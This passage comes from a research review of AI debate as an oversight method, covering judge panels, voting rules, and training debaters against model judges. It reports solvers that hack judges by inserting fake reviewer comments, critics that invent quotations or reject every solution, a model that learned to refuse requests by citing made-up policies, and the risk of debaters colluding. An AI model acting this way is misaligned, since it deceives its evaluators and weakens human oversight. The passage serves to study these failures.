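Debate raised the accuracy of simple majority votes from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and of weighted votes from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than the voting, since individuals in the same pool were right 61.3 per cent of the time after reading the debate. Simple voting added about one point to that figure, and weighted voting about four. A majority of three independent judges, each right 61.3 per cent of the time, would be right about 67 per cent of the time.

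Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In groups of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after discussion. When each person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the increase was not significant.

For models, the researchers formed panels of three or seven judges with assigned beliefs. Half the panels had one more judge with the true belief than with the false one, and the other half had the reverse. A simple majority vote would therefore be right about 50 per cent of the time unless the debate changed some judges' minds. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 53.8 per cent under simple voting and from 52.5 to 55.3 per cent under weighted voting. Neither gain was significant, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three.

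Requiring the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion, mainly because accuracy in panels with a correct majority fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for those in the majority.

Even without that requirement, minority judges often gave way, even when they were right. A lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Correct minorities gave way more often despite being more confident on average. The difference in how often they gave way was not significant once the researchers accounted for confidence.

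Panels of different models did better in discussion. In diverse panels of seven, correct minorities gave way to the majority 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong minorities 27.8 per cent. These panels' accuracy fell from 61.3 to 58.3 per cent after the judges read the debate, then rose to 64.3 per cent after discussion. The gain from discussion was significant, but the whole procedure raised accuracy by only 3 points. The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

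Panels face a harder test when debaters adapt to them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata emphasize the worst-case argument a debater could find, but the debaters in these experiments defended fixed statements and were not trained against the panel.

### Choosing and combining judges

Some designers try to improve a panel by changing which judges are on it. Li and colleagues trained a system to predict which judges would agree with human experts about a text, based on features such as its length and complexity. For each text, the system picks the judges it predicts will be most reliable and weights their scores by that predicted reliability. On summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, it matched human rankings better than single judges or fixed panels did. The system needs human scores for training, and nobody has shown that its predictions remain accurate when a debater is trying to fool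 the judges.

A designer can also change the voting rule. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had panels of up to six models accept a database query only if every member judged it correct. They chose this rule partly because a majority can amplify a shared bias. Small panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still accepted many correct ones, but the results depended heavily on which models were used.

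Suppose each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones. If their errors are independent, a unanimous panel accepts only 0.8 per cent of wrong answers and still accepts 73 per cent of right ones. If they all accept the same wrong answers, a unanimous panel still accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers, the same as a single judge.

Even copies of one judge can be made more independent by showing each a different view of the evidence. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared debate with an ensemble in which the same judge saw different random parts of an image. Debate did only slightly better, so a designer may be able to get much of debate's benefit without an opponent. The ensemble can't catch a flaw that the judge would miss from every view.

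### Changing what the judge sees and reports

Averaging a judge's scores over both speaking orders can cancel a constant advantage from speaking first. Suppose speaking first adds 0.10 to the probability a judge gives a side, and speaking second subtracts 0.10. A judge who would otherwise give Alice 0.55 gives her 0.65 when she speaks first and 0.45 when she speaks second, which average to 0.55. Swapping the order doesn't remove an advantage from jargon, because the same side benefits from it in both orders.

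The swap works best when both sides write simultaneously, as they did in the debates run by Carro and colleagues. If they take turns, the second speaker can respond to the first, so reversing the transcript puts replies before the points they answer. In an earlier experiment, Carro's group found that taking turns can favour the second speaker, while the human judges in the detective debates favoured the first. Designers should therefore measure the direction of the bias before correcting for it.

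Some evidence supports hiding participants' identities from model judges. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2026) reports that anonymising the participants and varying their roles reduced judges' preferences for a particular position and for longer answers. However, a judge that prefers text like its own may still recognise the writing style after names are removed.

Checklists are less well tested in AI debate. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict, and cite research in which similar methods made real judges' decisions more consistent. In their own study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others who gave explanations. But careful readers may both mention physical evidence more and judge better, so this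 doesn't show that telling people to look for it would help. Detailed instructions can also backfire with model judges, as the invented counterexamples in the programming debates showed.

Asking judges for a probability before and after the debate shows how much it changed their minds, and the second answer can also help identify which verdicts to trust. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all judges. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0 per cent, and 27.6 per cent of the judgements met it.

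*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether weighting judges' votes by their confidence would improve training. A debater rewarded by such votes would gain by making judges more certain as well as by winning them over. If it learned to make judges more confident without making them more accurate, the weighting would give more influence to the judges it had misled.

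## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's verdict?

Testing a judge shows how it handles the arguments debaters already make, but training debaters against it also pushes them to find arguments that win. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that always fools the judge. A test of 500 debates has a 61 per cent chance of missing the trick. A small training run of 51,200 debates would produce it about 51 times even if it stayed that rare, and training makes it more common by rewarding it.

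Good results with untrained debaters, such as those of Elasky and colleagues, don't show what training would do. A judge's test scores don't reliably predict this either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used model judges to train other models on tasks without checkable answers. Judges with fairly similar test scores had very different effects over as many as 1,200 updates.

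### The first trained debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used questions about stories the judge couldn't read. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in its side at the end of the debate. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over training. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

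The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants seemed to quote less, and they mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also carried over better to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained against. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants.

Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77 per cent after a debate and 75 per cent after reading arguments by two consultants who never saw each other's. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. Later researchers let the model choose its own answer and measured whether those answers improved.

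### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger experiment of this kind, using problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. The judge got 66.7 per cent right when it tried to solve the validation problems, which were held out from training. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

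A debate in the main experiment went as follows:

1. The solver reasoned privately, then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and gave eight independent verdicts.
4. The solver's reward *r* was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two split gave them 0.75 and 0.25.
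5. The researchers then applied the word-limit deduction and, for invalid formatting, the replacement reward of −1.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read the solution alone. They also trained a solver directly on the correct answers to estimate the best result they could expect. The other runs used the correct answers only to measure progress. After training, they kept only the solver's first answer.

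### How to detect judge hacking

A rising reward can mean that the solver is improving or that it is getting better at fooling the judge. To distinguish the two, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

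Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to fool the judge:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The reward has risen by two fifths, although the solver is no better at mathematics. The coefficient has fallen, and Kenton and colleagues use such a fall to measure judge hacking. The coefficient could also fall without judge hacking, since a better solver's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Comparing training methods that reach similar accuracy helps rule this out.

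### Accuracy with and without a critic

The solver did best when it trained on correct answers, but adding a critic recovered nearly half of what it lost by training on the judge's verdicts instead:

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

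The critic's contribution was 2.1 points out of a gap of 4.7, or about 45 per cent.

The methods differed more after the peak. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed high for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The table shows each method at its best, which the researchers could identify only because they had the correct answers. Someone training a model on questions without known answers wouldn't know when to stop, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer.

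The 2.1-point gain is less certain than the later difference. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treated several answers to the same problem as independent. The 45 per cent figure also depends on a single run with correct answers.

Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers made each update four times smaller to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions.

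### What the solver and critic learned

A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, during the day. The secretary always types the top letter. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch?

A solver trained without a critic assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. The order would then depend only on which of the first seven letters remained, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

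The solver added comments from an imaginary judge and critic to its solution, including the remark that "Bob can't find flaws". The real judge accepted the answer. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such impersonation 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Solvers trained with a critic didn't develop these habits, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble about wording, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It conceded often early in training but rarely later. Critics told to confirm correct solutions came to behave like those told to attack every solution, because both had the same reward.

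Training also overrode an instruction to give wrong answers, and solvers that started with this instruction eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct than one that had only been instructed to do so.

### An extra round for a weaker judge

A weaker judge benefited more from hearing the solver's rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The solver's accuracy was also higher with a critique than without one, and highest with both a critique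 and a rebuttal.

With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and only a critique. A rebuttal had not helped the normal judge, apparently because its performance had not dropped without one.

When the weakened judge read only a solution and critique, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In the longer debates, the solver replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, so the extra round led to better verdicts without making the arguments more honest.

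### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, the critic learned to win by writing much longer critiques, until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the debaters.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver must write a solution that withstands any attack. Some advantage may be useful, since it pushes the solver to write a convincing solution. But if the critic wins whether or not the solver is right, the solver can't learn from the reward to be right. Suppose the judge initially accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 2 per cent of either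 kind, the solver can expect no more reward for a right answer than for a wrong one.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. The researchers didn't test higher limits.

The limits also restrict useful criticism. The flaw in the letters problem takes one sentence to explain: letter 9 could arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. A subtle mistake in a long proof might take several paragraphs. The critic can reason privately as much as it likes to find such a mistake, but may not have room to explain it to the judge.

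Restricting the solver's format was no substitute for a critic. Kenton and colleagues made a solver without an opponent write short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. Hacking was also faster than in the baseline when the judge chose between two solutions.

### When critics exploited the judge

The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse. In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With debate, its final accuracy fell between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on correct answers.

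However, the critic learned to harshly condemn almost every solution. In the longer debates, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 updates, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. A stronger judge, the same Qwen3 model that the debaters started from, showed the same trend, but slower and milder.

The solver probably kept improving because a right answer was still more likely to win than a wrong one. A judge that accepts 30 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one.

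Wells and colleagues blame judge hacking on the rules of the debate, which reward the critic for every rejection and let it speak last. But the critic had the same advantages in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, and the judge's performance didn't decline. These rules may contribute to judge hacking, but they aren't enough to cause it on their own.

Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

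Critique length is another possible explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 English words, several times the highest limit that Kenton and colleagues used. In their study, critics with no word limit dominated the debate. The two studies also used different models and judges, and neither varied these factors one at a time. Wells and colleagues report results from only one random seed, so their findings are preliminary.

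### Does the critic have to learn too?

The critic may need to be trained, even though Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from selecting stronger critiques. In preliminary training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse.

One possible reason is that Arcadia's method selected among solutions to each question separately, so the solver couldn't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, as it could in training. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, they found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A solver could therefore learn to beat a frozen critic much as it learns to beat a frozen judge.

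But a skilled critic may still fail to convince the judge of the truth. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

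More elaborate debate rules may also be harder to learn. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, and neither player learned reliably. These models were small and often broke claims into unrelated subclaims, so the result is weak evidence of how larger models would do.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking?

The weakened judge in the DeepMind experiments was easier to hack, which could be because it was worse at judging or because it was further behind the solver. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) tried to separate these two effects.

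Wang trained solvers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, without a critic, for 150 to 250 updates. The judges were frozen and answered only yes or no. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16 per cent of the smaller solver's wrong answers before training and 47 per cent late in training. Wang measured this increase as a share of the wrong answers the judge had originally rejected, which gives (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 37 per cent. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the figure was about 98 per cent.

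Across 12 combinations of judge and solver, judges that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less (rank correlation −0.69, 95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone was a poor predictor, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three different families reached fooled rates of 37, 67 and 85 per cent.

To study the pace of hacking, Wang compared two pairings:

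| Solver | Judge | Judge's size relative to solver | Updates until the judge was half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 6.3 times | about 26 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 4.9 times | about 90 |

If the gap between judge and solver determined how soon the solver fooled the judge, fooling the judge with the larger lead should have taken at least as long. Instead, the solver fooled it about 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison pointed in the same direction, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it could solve about as many of the problems, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the debaters.

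None of the 12 combinations produced a detectable improvement in the solver's accuracy on new problems. The wrong answers that fooled the judges were often fluent and mostly correct. In one, the solver correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A critic could have pointed out the mistake in a few words, but the study didn't include a critic.

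### Conditions nobody has tested

Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters only on mathematics problems with definite answers. On a subjective question, such as which of two essays is better, a judge may find it much harder to distinguish a sound argument from a persuasive one. Researchers would also find it harder to tell whether training had worked. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers.

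Tricks that a model learns against one judge may also work on another. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasoned before scoring. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that the request had supposedly broken, and declare its refusal appropriate. It also scored highly with a much larger judge that the researchers had treated as their gold standard. The model trained without an opponent, which might have exposed the invented policy.

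None of these experiments used human judges during training. Arnesen and colleagues trained their model judge on past human verdicts, but people didn't judge the new debates. One obstacle is the time human judging would take. A run like that of Wells and colleagues, with 100 updates of 512 debates each, would take people more than 8,500 hours to judge at ten minutes per debate.

There is also little evidence about debaters much stronger than their judges. The DeepMind solver peaked at 74.7 per cent, only 8 points above the judge's score when it solved the problems itself, and the two models had similar designs and training data. A solver much more capable than its judge might make mistakes that the critic could find but not explain to the judge.

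Debate training also relies on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues start with models that they don't expect to collude, and hope that rewarding each side for beating the other will keep them from starting to. A model that already had some other aim could pursue it in both roles, deliberately overlooking the solver's mistakes when it played the critic.
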